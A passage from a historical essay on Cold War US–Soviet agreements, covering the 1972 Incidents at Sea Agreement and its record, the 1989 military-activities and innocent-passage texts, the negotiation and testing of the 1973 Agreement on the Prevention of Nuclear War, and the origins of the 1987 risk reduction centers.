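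Crews also needed to tell each other what they were about to do. Few officers spoke the other side's language, so the agreement relied on the International Code of Signals, in which flags or letter groups have fixed meanings, and allowed the navies to agree on further signals. They drew up special ones for activities that merchant ships do not carry out. For example, a carrier could announce that it was preparing to launch aircraft on a particular course. A Soviet captain who held that course after seeing the signal could no longer claim to have misunderstood.

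Under Article VI, each country must warn sailors and pilots of any planned activity on the high seas that could endanger them, such as a missile firing, normally three to five days ahead. The warnings go out in the public notices that all ships and aircraft receive. Unlike the negotiators of 1971, the navies set a specific notice period, perhaps because everyone at sea already used such notices and the notices revealed few secrets.

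After an incident, the US Navy gives its account to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, the officer who represents the Soviet Navy at the embassy there, and the Soviet Navy gives its account to the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations from the two navies also meet every year to review the agreement. Its first term was three years, and it has renewed automatically for three years at a time since then, although either side may end it with six months' notice.

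Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the Americans at the first annual review, held in Washington in May 1973. In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler quotes Weinel's instructions to his delegation, who were not to posture or try to collect intelligence, and were to admit to themselves "that the Russians could be right". The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev angrily asked where it was, Weinel replied that his people had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and afterwards told people how honest Weinel was.

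That meeting led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised that its warships and military aircraft would not simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships, including merchant ships and fishing boats. The protocol does not require a fishing boat to keep out of a warship's way.

### From the manoeuvre to the review

In a hypothetical encounter in March 1976, an American carrier in the Ionian Sea is about to launch aircraft. A Soviet destroyer has been following it all morning from one kilometre away. The carrier turns into the wind and hoists the signal for flight operations. The destroyer speeds up, crosses 300 metres ahead and swings its missile launcher towards the carrier. The American captain stops the launch and turns away.

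He can already identify three breaches by the destroyer, which came too close, hindered flight operations and aimed a weapon. The rules also help him decide how to respond. Because the Soviet Navy has prohibited its captains from aiming launchers in this way, he can treat the act as misconduct to report, provided that nothing else suggests an attack. He keeps his own weapons pointed fore and aft, repeats the signal, and orders his crew to photograph the destroyer and save the radar plot.

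The report reaches Washington that evening. Naval staff officers compare it with the text of the agreement and drop the complaint about distance, because the carrier was itself turning and the plot is unclear. The next day they call in the Soviet attaché and give him the time, the position and the other two complaints. He forwards them to Moscow, where the naval staff questions the destroyer's captain. The captain says the carrier turned towards him and his crew was doing routine maintenance on the launcher. A few weeks later, the American attaché in Moscow receives a reply based on his account.

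In May the two delegations compare their photographs and plots. The Soviet admiral does not admit a violation but says he will remind his captains about carriers launching aircraft. He then complains that American fighters have flown too close to Soviet bombers, and the Americans agree to look into it.

The agreement provides for no judge or penalty, so the case ends with the meeting. The Americans will learn whether it worked by watching what Soviet destroyers do over the following year. Still, the Soviet officers at the meeting can give orders to the fleets concerned, unlike a diplomat who receives a protest note. Both sides also saw the event, unlike the two governments in the case of the missing aircraft.

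### Bad years on the high seas

The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 tested the agreement when it was less than eighteen months old. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred between them. He sensibly gives the agreement only part of the credit, since both governments had strong reasons to restrain their captains during the crisis anyway.

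The agreement faced a harder test in the spring of 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and relations with Washington were at their worst for years. The US Navy sent a landing ship, USS Harlan County, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, but two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April.

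Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May. On 29 April one of his vice admirals asked the Defense Department to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. Cifrino added that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had eight to raise. Cifrino won the argument, and the delegation went to Moscow.

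This case shows the attaché channel at its weakest, since incidents continued after the complaint. It also shows why a fixed date for the annual review was useful. If the Americans had needed to request a special meeting, they would have had to do so when they were least inclined to talk to Moscow. Because the review was already scheduled, officials who wanted to stay away had to make the case for doing so.

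The Americans also showed their displeasure by cutting the meeting from ten days to five and dropping the usual sightseeing tour. The Soviet delegates were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reduced format continued under Reagan. In 1981 the visitors toured the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia, whereas in 1979 they had travelled to New York and Newport.

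Papers from April 1981 in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file show why the new administration kept the talks. The State Department told the White House that they had taken place every year and gave "rapid airing" to problems between the fleets. Dennis Blair, who had attended one session, called them the only standing channel between the two navies and said the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". Pedrozo likewise writes that the Soviet Navy, which had always ranked below the army at home, now had a relationship with the Americans that the army lacked.

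On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, an airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace near Sakhalin Island. Soviet naval vessels then interfered with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth later called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the agreed channel, and according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviet delegates open about their conduct and eager to restore confidence.

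The Soviet Navy may have stopped for other reasons. The search ended within a couple of months, and international outrage over the airliner gave Moscow good reason to avoid another clash. Foley and Kurth were also describing a process their own navy was proud of. But the conciliatory tone of 1984 is hard to explain unless the Soviet officers had something to lose. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought they did, because the Soviet Navy saw the agreement as a political one that set it apart from the other Soviet services, while the Americans saw it as technical.

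### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, and does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

According to Bogart's review of the same name, Winkler's 2017 book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 adversarial encounters from 1945 to 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents after that, including some with China. That is an average of about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, which would be hardly any improvement, but the two lists probably don't measure the same thing. An encounter from 1955 had to be serious enough to leave a trace in the archives, while after 1972 a badly aimed searchlight could count as a reportable breach. Nine a year is also far below the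 100 in Pedrozo's account, which must include many lesser events.

American officials consistently described a large fall in incidents. The State Department wrote in 1981 that the agreement had "dramatically reduced" dangerous incidents involving ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, John Lehman, Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman was building up the fleet to confront the Soviet Navy and had little reason to overstate the agreement's success. It is therefore fairly certain that incidents became less frequent, but uncertain by how much.

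Détente, rather than the agreement, may explain the fall in incidents, which began in the same years as the summits. Both leaders wanted calm, and captains may have followed the political mood. If so, incidents should have returned to their old level after 1979. They did increase at times, as in the Barents Sea, but Lehman made his remark after the worst years of the renewed Cold War.

Changed deployments may also account for part of the early decline. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one reason for the two fleets to crowd into the same Asian waters. But this cannot explain the 1980s. According to *Cold War at sea*, new American policies and strategy then brought the fleets into closer contact again, yet their behaviour stayed correct and professional, with small exceptions.

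Soviet seamanship must also have improved as a new ocean-going navy gained experience. That would have reduced mistakes, though probably over many years, but it would have done little to stop deliberate harassment, which requires some skill. Lehman said in 1983 that when a kind of harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He also said that, after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. Practices that changed after a meeting were probably deliberate, so the agreement seems to have changed behaviour that experience alone would not have.

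Reporting is the hardest factor to assess. The new channel gave crews a reason to record events they would once have ignored, which would have raised the count and hidden part of the improvement. It also gave both navies an interest in calling the agreement a success, and some officers may have let small violations pass before a review. No Soviet count is available for comparison.

The agreement probably made a real contribution, with détente and the end of the Vietnam War helping in the early years. Zhang is more sceptical in *Beyond Competition*, arguing from American records of the negotiation that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The documents of 1971 support him on motives, since American officials kept asking how to protect their intelligence work. But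 the agreement could reduce the risk of unintended war without making the two countries any friendlier, because ships that follow each other at a safe distance are considerably less likely to start one than ships that collide.

### Submarines, territorial waters and the understandings of 1989

Zhang's argument is strongest for submarines. Ships exercising with a submerged submarine have to show a signal, but the agreement sets no rules for encounters between submerged submarines. The encyclopedia entry on the agreement attributes this omission to American insistence. American submarines secretly followed Soviet ones, including those carrying nuclear missiles, and a duty to signal or keep well clear would have ended the practice. The agreement therefore left captains to use their own discretion in the encounters where a collision might have alarmed the two governments most. In February 1992,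 after the Soviet Union had broken up, the submarine USS Baton Rouge collided with a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea.

The agreement also did not cover territorial waters, since it applies only on and over the high seas. International law gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, which lets them cross without stopping as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace or security. The Soviet government allowed foreign warships this right only along routes it had designated, and it had designated none in the Black Sea. The United States rejected this restriction, and during the 1980s it ran an assertive programme of sending warships through waters where it considered a coastal state's claims excessive.

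On 12 February 1988 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. Two Soviet warships warned them to leave and then deliberately bumped them, causing light damage. Pedrozo lists this among the problems in keeping the agreement, but it differed from those in the Barents Sea and near Sakhalin. The Soviet captains were enforcing their government's reading of the law, which the US Navy had come to contest, rather than losing control of a game of chicken. A rule about keeping well clear could not settle that legal dispute.

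The two governments dealt with parts of this in the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which their most senior officers, Admiral William Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed in Moscow on 12 June 1989. It extended the approach of 1972 to all the armed forces, including troops on land. It covers four dangers: entering the other country's territory by mistake or in distress, using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering operations in areas that the two sides have marked for special caution, and interfering with command networks in a way that could cause harm. Forces in one of these situations must try to contact each other, and the agreement sets out radio frequencies and phrases for this. The crew of an aircraft that strays across a border therefore has a better chance of explaining the mistake before being fired on.

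The June agreement did not resolve the legal dispute over warships that deliberately enter territorial waters. Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze addressed the dispute on 23 September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in a joint statement, the Uniform Interpretation of the Rules of International Law Governing Innocent Passage. Under it, all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. A coastal state that doubts whether a passage is innocent must tell the ship and give it a chance to explain or correct its conduct. If a warship breaks the state's laws and ignores a request to comply, the state may require it to leave.

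This was an American victory on paper, but McKinney, in an article on the lessons of Jackson Hole for later policymakers, treats it as a bargain. Moscow explicitly accepted the American reading of the law. Washington kept its right of passage but made an implicit commitment in return, letting it be known that it had no intention of sending warships through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea again. Neither 1989 text mentioned one submarine following another.

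### Other countries, and the agreement today

Other NATO governments copied the 1972 agreement once it had a track record. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven besides the United States, beginning with Britain in 1986 and West Germany in 1988. France, Italy, Norway, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Greece and Portugal followed, and Turkey signed with Russia in 2004. Raynova notes that some of the later texts ban further kinds of harassment, such as using lasers or firing signal rockets towards ships and aircraft. Norway and Russia have since updated theirs to cover remotely operated craft, according to High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea*.

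In March 1989 Moscow also proposed a single agreement on incidents in all the waters around Europe, but packaged it with limits on naval exercises, which the United States would not accept. Lacy, writing for the research organisation RAND, points out that Washington had itself proposed the 1972 agreement and then resisted nearly every other naval measure. The difference was that the 1972 rules restricted how ships behaved when they met, while many later Soviet proposals would have restricted where ships could go.

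Russia inherited the agreement from the Soviet Union, and the annual meetings continued, with some breaks of several years. Close passes have become more frequent since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2016 two Su-24s flew repeatedly at low level past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within fifty feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The two sides kept meeting despite these incidents. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records consultations in Washington on 18 July 2019, a year after a meeting in Moscow, and says they covered intercepts between aircraft, a subject Warner had no authority to discuss in 1971.

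Nobody planned a celebration for the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Winkler wrote then that the war might justify withdrawing from such agreements, but argued that negotiators had designed them for periods like this, when one crew's mistake could look like an act of war. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) said that more incidents were likely as navies followed each other more closely, and that it was unclear how well the existing arrangements would handle them.

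## Promising restraint and consultation: the 1973 agreement

The agreements of 1971 and 1972 dealt with specific kinds of events, such as a stray missile or a near-collision. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, covers almost any dispute that could lead either country into nuclear war. It grew out of a narrower but more drastic Soviet proposal that the two countries renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. American negotiators spent about a year turning that proposal into a general statement of good conduct with a duty to consult.

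### The Soviet offer

Brezhnev raised the idea with Kissinger in Moscow in April 1972, while they were preparing the first summit. On 8 May Nixon announced that American forces were mining the ports of North Vietnam, which Soviet ships used, and Washington waited to see whether Moscow would cancel the summit. On 12 May Dobrynin brought Kissinger the text of a treaty. According to *Summit in the Balance* (2006), a collection of State Department documents, Dobrynin said the text was really his answer to Kissinger's questions about whether the summit would go ahead. Kissinger replied that he would have to discuss the treaty with America's allies, and Dobrynin suggested that Rogers could raise it at a NATO meeting once the two governments had agreed.

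Kissinger telephoned Nixon a quarter of an hour later. "We can't do it but I'm just diddling him along on it," he said. They spent more of the call discussing the hydrofoil Brezhnev wanted to give Nixon and which American car to give Brezhnev in return.

Kissinger later told British officials that he had not agreed to let the two leaders discuss the treaty in Moscow. But the Federation of American Scientists says that in the last session of the summit the two sides exchanged general ideas about preventing nuclear war, so the subject probably came up in some form. On 29 May the leaders signed the Basic Principles of Relations. American Foreign Relations' *The high point of superpower diplomacy* describes the declaration as a Soviet draft that the Americans accepted almost unchanged, and criticises it for substituting appearance for substance. The 1973 agreement reused some of the declaration's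 wording.

Brezhnev sent Nixon a revised draft treaty on 20 July. Article I contained the binding promise not to use nuclear weapons. Article II, like the 1970 proposal on provocative attack, was meant to stop other states from drawing the two powers into a nuclear conflict. Article III preserved existing duties to allies.

### What the promise would have done to NATO

NATO did not expect to stop a full-scale Soviet attack in Europe with conventional forces alone, so it threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. It might begin with short-range weapons on the battlefield and, if necessary, go on to fire American missiles at the Soviet Union. NATO governments hoped this threat would deter Moscow from attacking.

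Suppose that in 1975 Soviet tank divisions entered West Germany and broke through NATO's defences within a week. Without the treaty, Soviet planners would have to consider that an American president might launch nuclear strikes on air bases or even cities in the Soviet Union. The treaty would commit him not to do so. He might break his promise to save an ally, but West Germany could not count on it, and Soviet planners would have one more reason to think he would hold back. The Soviet Union would give up much less by making the same promise, because its larger army in Europe gave it less need to use nuclear weapons first.

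On 21 July Kissinger asked Dobrynin whether the treaty would still allow a nuclear response in three situations: a conventional attack on a treaty ally, an attack on a friendly state without a treaty (as in the Middle East), and a move that seriously upset the global balance. For the last, he gave the example of Soviet or American troops arriving in India.

The Soviet answer of 7 September appears in the State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*. Moscow accepted the first exception and rejected the other two. If the treaty also allowed nuclear weapons in those cases, the Soviet leaders asked, "in what situations would it be valid at all?" The objection was fair, because the American exceptions covered most of the ways a US–Soviet war was likely to begin.

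But the Soviet concession on allies came with the condition that both powers "localize" the use of nuclear weapons and do nothing that might turn their own countries into targets. If the Soviet Union invaded West Germany, NATO could presumably use nuclear weapons against Soviet divisions on West German soil but not against the Soviet Union itself. The condition would therefore have removed the threat of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory, the part of NATO's threat that Soviet leaders had most reason to fear.

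Moscow also planned to propose a public version of the idea. According to the State Department's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972), it told Washington on 13 September that it would ask the UN General Assembly to adopt a declaration against the use of force and for a permanent ban on using nuclear weapons.

### Operation Hullabaloo

Kissinger kept the proposal from the State Department but showed it to the British. On 10 August 1972 he received Sir Thomas Brimelow, a senior British diplomat and expert on the Soviet Union, at the White House. No American official outside the White House yet knew of the Soviet drafts. Kissinger disliked two replies that his own staff had written, so Brimelow and Sonnenfeldt wrote a third and brought it to him that afternoon. The British called the affair "Hullabaloo", a code name they did not share with Kissinger.

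That day Brimelow mainly stressed that the United States would continue to honour its obligations under the UN Charter and its treaties, in order to limit the doubts that any such document would raise among NATO's European members. Privately, he advised London that it would be better not to follow up the Soviet proposals, because any text that Moscow could accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent. But he doubted that anyone could talk the White House out of pursuing them, and concluded that Britain should concentrate on making the American reply harmless.

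The British government had a separate reason to be helpful. On the same day, one of Brimelow's companions, from the Ministry of Defence, attended a meeting Kissinger had arranged about American options for modernising Britain's nuclear missiles. The British continued drafting over the winter, and by March 1973 Kissinger was discussing changes to a British text.

Kissinger gave Brimelow several reasons for not simply refusing the Soviet offer. The administration did not want to rebuff Brezhnev because it had to show that it was ready to work for détente if it wanted to act firmly on other occasions. Kissinger also expected the Soviet position to soften. In his experience, Soviet negotiators opened with an extreme demand and gradually retreated when the other side stayed calm.

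Kissinger had told the Chinese about the proposal before he told the British. On 4 August China's ambassador to the United Nations, Huang Hua, read him a formal reply, which the U.S. Department of State has released. In it, China called the Soviet proposal "nakedly aimed" at nuclear domination of the world. China argued that such a treaty would leave the two superpowers safe from each other and free to threaten everyone else. It wanted a complete ban on nuclear weapons and, as a first step, a promise by all nuclear states not to use them against each other or against countries without them.

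Huang asked whether the United States agreed. Kissinger answered by talking about Soviet conventional forces in Europe, because the Chinese proposal, like the Soviet one, would have ruled out NATO's nuclear threat. He assured Huang that Washington would not accept the Soviet text and was looking for wording that "deprives this proposal of its substantive content".

At lunch on 2 October 1972 Kissinger handed Gromyko an American draft in which the two governments declared that they intended to work towards binding obligations precluding the use of nuclear weapons. Gromyko objected at once that this was only a goal, and weaker than the Basic Principles. Kissinger offered to change "intend" to "will". Dobrynin asked whether the Americans were planning to use nuclear weapons. "Obviously not," Kissinger replied, but added that the allies depended more on them for their own defence.

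According to the U.S. State Department record, Kissinger then gave ground, suggesting that the Americans might essentially accept the binding promise in Article I and put their qualifications elsewhere in the document. He said he would give a definite answer in November and asked Gromyko not to treat this as a formal reply. The binding promise was later dropped.

### From obligation to objective

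Kissinger spent four days in May 1973 with Brezhnev at Zavidovo, a hunting lodge north-west of Moscow, where they settled most of the agreement's text. On 15 May he secretly received Han Hsu, the deputy head of China's new liaison office in Washington, in the Map Room of the White House. Kissinger gave Han the last Soviet draft and the version negotiated at Zavidovo, with an American commentary on each article. The table compares that Soviet draft, from the U.S. Department of State record of the meeting, with the signed text in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974).

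| Article | Last Soviet draft, spring 1973 | Signed text | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, nuclear danger | The two countries "solemnly agree to remove" the danger of nuclear war and nuclear use | Removing the danger is "an objective of their policies" | An obligation becomes a goal |
| I, confrontations | They will do "all that is necessary" to exclude nuclear war between them | They will "act in such a manner as to" exclude it, and also exclude nuclear war with other countries | Softer wording, but it also covers a Soviet war with China |
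| II, use of force | They will refrain from force or threats that may endanger peace | They "proceed from the premise" that each will refrain, in accordance with Article I | Restraint on nuclear weapons depends on restraint in using any force |
| III, other relations | They will act consistently with the agreement, which does not affect other countries' interests | Keeps the first part; a similar assurance to other countries moves to the preamble | Little practical change |
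| IV, consultation | They must consult over any risk of nuclear conflict, including one between two other states | They must consult only if the war could involve one of them | No general right to manage other countries' conflicts |
| V, informing others | Each may inform its allies about consultations | Each may also inform the United Nations and any other government | Less exclusive |
| VI, existing duties | Protects duties in "appropriate treaties and agreements" | Adds "other appropriate documents" | Covers letters and communiqués as well as treaties |

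The Soviet draft had already dropped the outright promise of 1972, and the new wording of Article I removed what was left of it. The Americans cared even more about the link between Articles I and II. In the example of the tank divisions, the Soviet Union has used force against a US ally, so the premise of the agreement no longer holds. Washington could then argue that its own restraint on nuclear weapons had also lapsed.

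The negotiators made a few more changes before June. They removed the word "solemnly" from Articles I and II, where it still appeared in the version Han received. The agreement came into force on signature, and Article VII gave it unlimited duration.

Kissinger told Han that he had three aims. The first was to gain time. The second was to legally oblige Moscow to consult before any military action, so that a Soviet attack without consultation would give Washington grounds to respond even where it had no alliance. The third was to ensure that any Soviet attack came suddenly, during a period of relaxed relations, because a long period of tension "confuses the issue" of who is to blame. These aims would have appealed to a Chinese listener, much as his talk of keeping up détente had suited Brimelow. Both accounts may be true, but Kissinger was trying to reassure each government about a document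 that it disliked.

Nixon wanted a successful second summit and saw the agreement partly as a way to win Soviet cooperation on other matters. *Preventing Nuclear War* (Kleiman, 1973) reports that some European officials suspected Brezhnev of exploiting the Watergate scandal, which made Nixon keener on a harmonious summit. This may have influenced the last months of the talks, but the White House had decided in the summer of 1972 to keep them going, well before the scandal weakened him. Nixon does not seem to have expected much from the text, since he told his press secretary on the day he signed it that every war starts by breaking a treaty.

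Brezhnev wanted recognition as an equal. Kleiman, an American journalist writing in London that September, notes that Brezhnev spoke of the two powers' "special responsibility" for world peace, and that Soviet commentators ranked the agreement first among some twenty that the countries had signed since May 1972. Brezhnev also wanted American cooperation against China. Kissinger told Han that Brezhnev, at a picnic after a day's hunting at Zavidovo, had said that the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint responsibility to stop China from becoming a great nuclear power. Kissinger said he had rejected the idea. He had good reason to make Moscow sound menacing to the Chinese, but he told a similar story to the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in London on 9 May.

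### The duty to consult, and its exceptions

Much of the agreement repeats earlier promises. The Basic Principles had already committed the two countries to avoid military confrontations and situations that could dangerously worsen their relations. The main addition was Article IV.

In three situations, Article IV requires the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk of nuclear conflict. The first is when US–Soviet relations appear to involve such a risk, as in a crisis over Berlin. The second is when one of the two may be close to a nuclear conflict with another country, as the Soviet Union seemed to be with China in 1969. The third is when a dispute between other countries threatens to draw one of them into a nuclear war, as a war between Israel and Egypt could.

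The word "shall" makes this more binding than Article I. But the article does not specify to whom the risk must "appear", so one government can see a nuclear danger where the other sees an ordinary quarrel. It does not specify a channel, a deadline or any facts that the governments must share. Nor does it require them to wait until the talks end before moving their forces, or to reach an agreement.

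A government can fulfil a duty to notify without the other side's cooperation. If an American missile flies off course, Washington complies with the 1971 agreement by sending a message, and Moscow can later establish whether the message arrived and was true. A duty to consult requires both governments to take part, and the quality of the consultation depends on what they are willing to discuss. A foreign minister who calls in an ambassador to deliver an ultimatum has arguably consulted him. A breach is therefore much harder to prove, unless a government refuses to talk at all.

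Consultation, on the other hand, can begin before anything has gone wrong, and it can deal with intentions. No list of reportable accidents would have included a Soviet plan to attack Chinese nuclear sites, but under Article IV the United States could demand to discuss such a plan as soon as it suspected one. Kleiman also pointed out the danger that Moscow might inform Washington shortly before an attack and then claim to have met its obligation. The duty to make every effort to avert the risk weighs against that claim, as does Article II, but the agreement gives no one the authority to rule on it.

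Article VI limits all the other articles. It protects the right of individual or collective self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows a state to defend itself and others to help it. It also protects the Charter's other provisions, including those on the powers of the Security Council, and each government's obligations to "its allies or other countries in treaties, agreements, and other appropriate documents".

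The Americans had pressed for the last phrase because they wanted it to cover presidential letters and the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, in which the United States and China had opposed any attempt to dominate Asia. The corresponding clause in the Basic Principles protects only obligations "earlier assumed". Article VI has no such limit, so it arguably protects commitments that either country made after 1973.

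Article VI would therefore let the United States defend West Germany against a Soviet attack by any means it could have used before the agreement. At a press conference on 25 June, Kissinger addressed whether Washington would have to consult Moscow first. He said that the agreement restrained diplomacy before a war and was "not a guide to action" once those restraints had failed. This is a reasonable reading of the two articles together, but it does not resolve the problem of the hours before an attack, when NATO might want to alert its forces and Article IV would require Washington to consult Moscow.

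### The allies' reaction

Many European officials learned of the agreement very late. Kleiman cites a West German minister who said the Americans had informed only three allied leaders, Heath, Chancellor Willy Brandt and President Georges Pompidou, and only in the final stages, but Heath's government had been helping with the text since the previous August. Brandt took his promise of secrecy so literally that he did not tell his own foreign and defence ministers.

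The French had an old grievance, because Washington had refused Charles de Gaulle's repeated requests between 1958 and 1962 for a right to consultation if nuclear war threatened anywhere in the world. It had now promised consultation to the Soviet Union. West Germans worried that during a conventional attack the Americans would try talking to Moscow first. Foreign Minister Walter Scheel flew to Washington in July, and Defence Minister Georg Leber followed within a week. Leber said on his return that he had been assured the agreement would become invalid the moment the East attacked a NATO member. Article VI protects obligations to allies, but it does not provide for the agreement to end after such an attack.

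American officials tried to calm the allies by playing down the agreement. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that it "does not mean a hell of a lot", and Kissinger at first gave the impression that it was not binding. But the agreement was also supposed to deter a Soviet attack on China. On 25 June Kissinger argued that any such attack would endanger international peace and so be inconsistent with the agreement. Playing it down risked weakening this deterrent, because Moscow could reasonably conclude that an agreement too weak to restrain the Americans in Europe was also too weak to protect China.

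### October 1973

The agreement's first serious test came within four months, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and had begun to fly out their advisers' families, but they did not warn Washington. Critics of détente called this silence a breach of the agreement. That is hard to establish from the wording, because Moscow could answer that an Arab–Israeli war did not yet appear to involve a risk of nuclear war.

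Within days the Soviet Union began flying weapons to Egypt and Syria, and the United States soon began a larger airlift to Israel. On 19 October, with Egypt in trouble, Brezhnev asked Nixon to send Kissinger, by now Secretary of State, to Moscow for urgent talks. Kissinger left that night. The two sides agreed on a ceasefire resolution, which the Security Council adopted on 22 October. These consultations were close to what Article IV describes, but they are weak evidence that the agreement changed anything, since the two governments had also consulted during the 1967 war, when no such duty existed.

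The ceasefire soon broke down, and Israeli troops surrounded Egypt's Third Army. On 24 October President Anwar Sadat asked both superpowers to send forces. That evening Dobrynin passed on a message from Brezhnev proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union send them together. Brezhnev added that if the United States could not join in, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting "unilaterally".

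Kissinger warned Dobrynin by telephone not to act before receiving an answer. He and a small group of senior officials then met in the White House without Nixon. Shortly before midnight, they raised the alert level of American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels. They did not tell Dobrynin. Early the next morning, a reply sent to Moscow in Nixon's name rejected joint intervention and warned that unilateral Soviet action would violate the Basic Principles and Article II of the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War.

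The United States thus invoked the agreement to make an accusation. It cited the article on the use of force and did not call for consultations under Article IV. Kissinger had planned for this use, among others. The commentary he gave Han in May said the first American objective was a text whose violation could "justify U.S. action" against Soviet attempts at domination.

Brezhnev had at least written before acting and had asked for a joint response. Under a generous reading of Article IV, his message was a consultation, although it contained a threat. The American conduct is harder to defend. A worldwide alert is a deliberate act that can lead to inadvertent war, and Washington ordered this one before answering the message that provoked it. Kissinger could argue that the two countries were consulting because he had been speaking to Dobrynin all evening. If the agreement had required each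 side to notify the other of nuclear alerts, he would have had to give notice or clearly violate it.

The crisis ended quickly. The Soviet leaders did not answer with a worldwide alert and sent no combat troops. On 25 October the Security Council set up a peacekeeping force that excluded soldiers from the Council's permanent members. American pressure on Israel to spare the Third Army had removed the main reason for Soviet intervention. The American alert may also have deterred Moscow, if it had meant to intervene. The reference to Article II probably added little to the effect of either the pressure or the alert.

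NATO governments learned of the alert only after it had begun, although it affected American forces on their territory. They had feared in June that the superpowers would manage a crisis without consulting them. In October the two powers negotiated a ceasefire alone and, three days later, approached a confrontation, again without consulting NATO governments.

### Was it worth having?

Kissinger later wrote that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive". In his memoirs he judged the text marginally useful, but thought the negotiation had been too secret and the agreement too complicated to explain to allies and China, as the United States had to do. The talks took more than a year of work at the highest level, upset the West Germans and the French, and forced Washington to tell its friends that a document the president had just signed changed very little.

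Some of this damage came from secrecy. The White House could have informed its other main allies early, as it did the British, and used its own experts. But openness would not have solved the whole problem because, as Brimelow had seen in August 1972, a text with enough content to interest Moscow would alarm NATO. The negotiators responded by removing content, which left a duty to consult that two governments in danger of nuclear war would probably have felt anyway.

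The best argument for the agreement is that Article IV, like the 1971 agreement, helps officials who want to talk against colleagues who regard talking as weakness. It also covers wars that begin between other countries, which the 1971 agreement barely addresses. The events of October 1973 give this argument some support up to the ceasefire, but very little on the night of the alert. American arms control specialists cited the agreement in 2018, and again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as a precedent for restraint and dialogue between hostile nuclear powers.

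The negotiation also let Washington avoid a treaty that would have weakened NATO, without openly rejecting Brezhnev when it wanted his cooperation on arms and Vietnam. Negotiating put off Brezhnev's proposal only for a while. On 24 November 1974 he met Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, and, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of State record, again proposed a treaty barring the two countries from using nuclear weapons against each other or anyone else. Ford asked whether it would cover tactical as well as strategic weapons, and they agreed to go on discussing it.

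## A permanent office for messages: the 1987 centers

None of the first three agreements created an office to carry it out. The American senators who began pushing for such offices in 1982 wanted them to do much more than the two governments agreed to in 1987.

### The senators' plan

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced an amendment that required the Pentagon to study several ways of reducing the risk of a nuclear confrontation, including "crisis control centers". Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Secretary of the Navy. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger replied in April 1983 and recommended facsimile machines for the hot line, a direct link between the two military commands, faster links between each government and its embassy, and a worldwide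 agreement to consult if terrorists caused a nuclear incident. He thought a multinational crisis center on neutral ground was unworkable and a US–Soviet one premature.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group that included two veterans of earlier administrations, James Schlesinger and Brent Scowcroft. The group reported in November 1983 and faulted the administration for passing over the centers. It wanted a center in each capital, open around the clock, with direct lines to the other center and to its own country's political and military leaders. Each government would post liaison officers to the other's center, as a first step towards jointly staffed centers.

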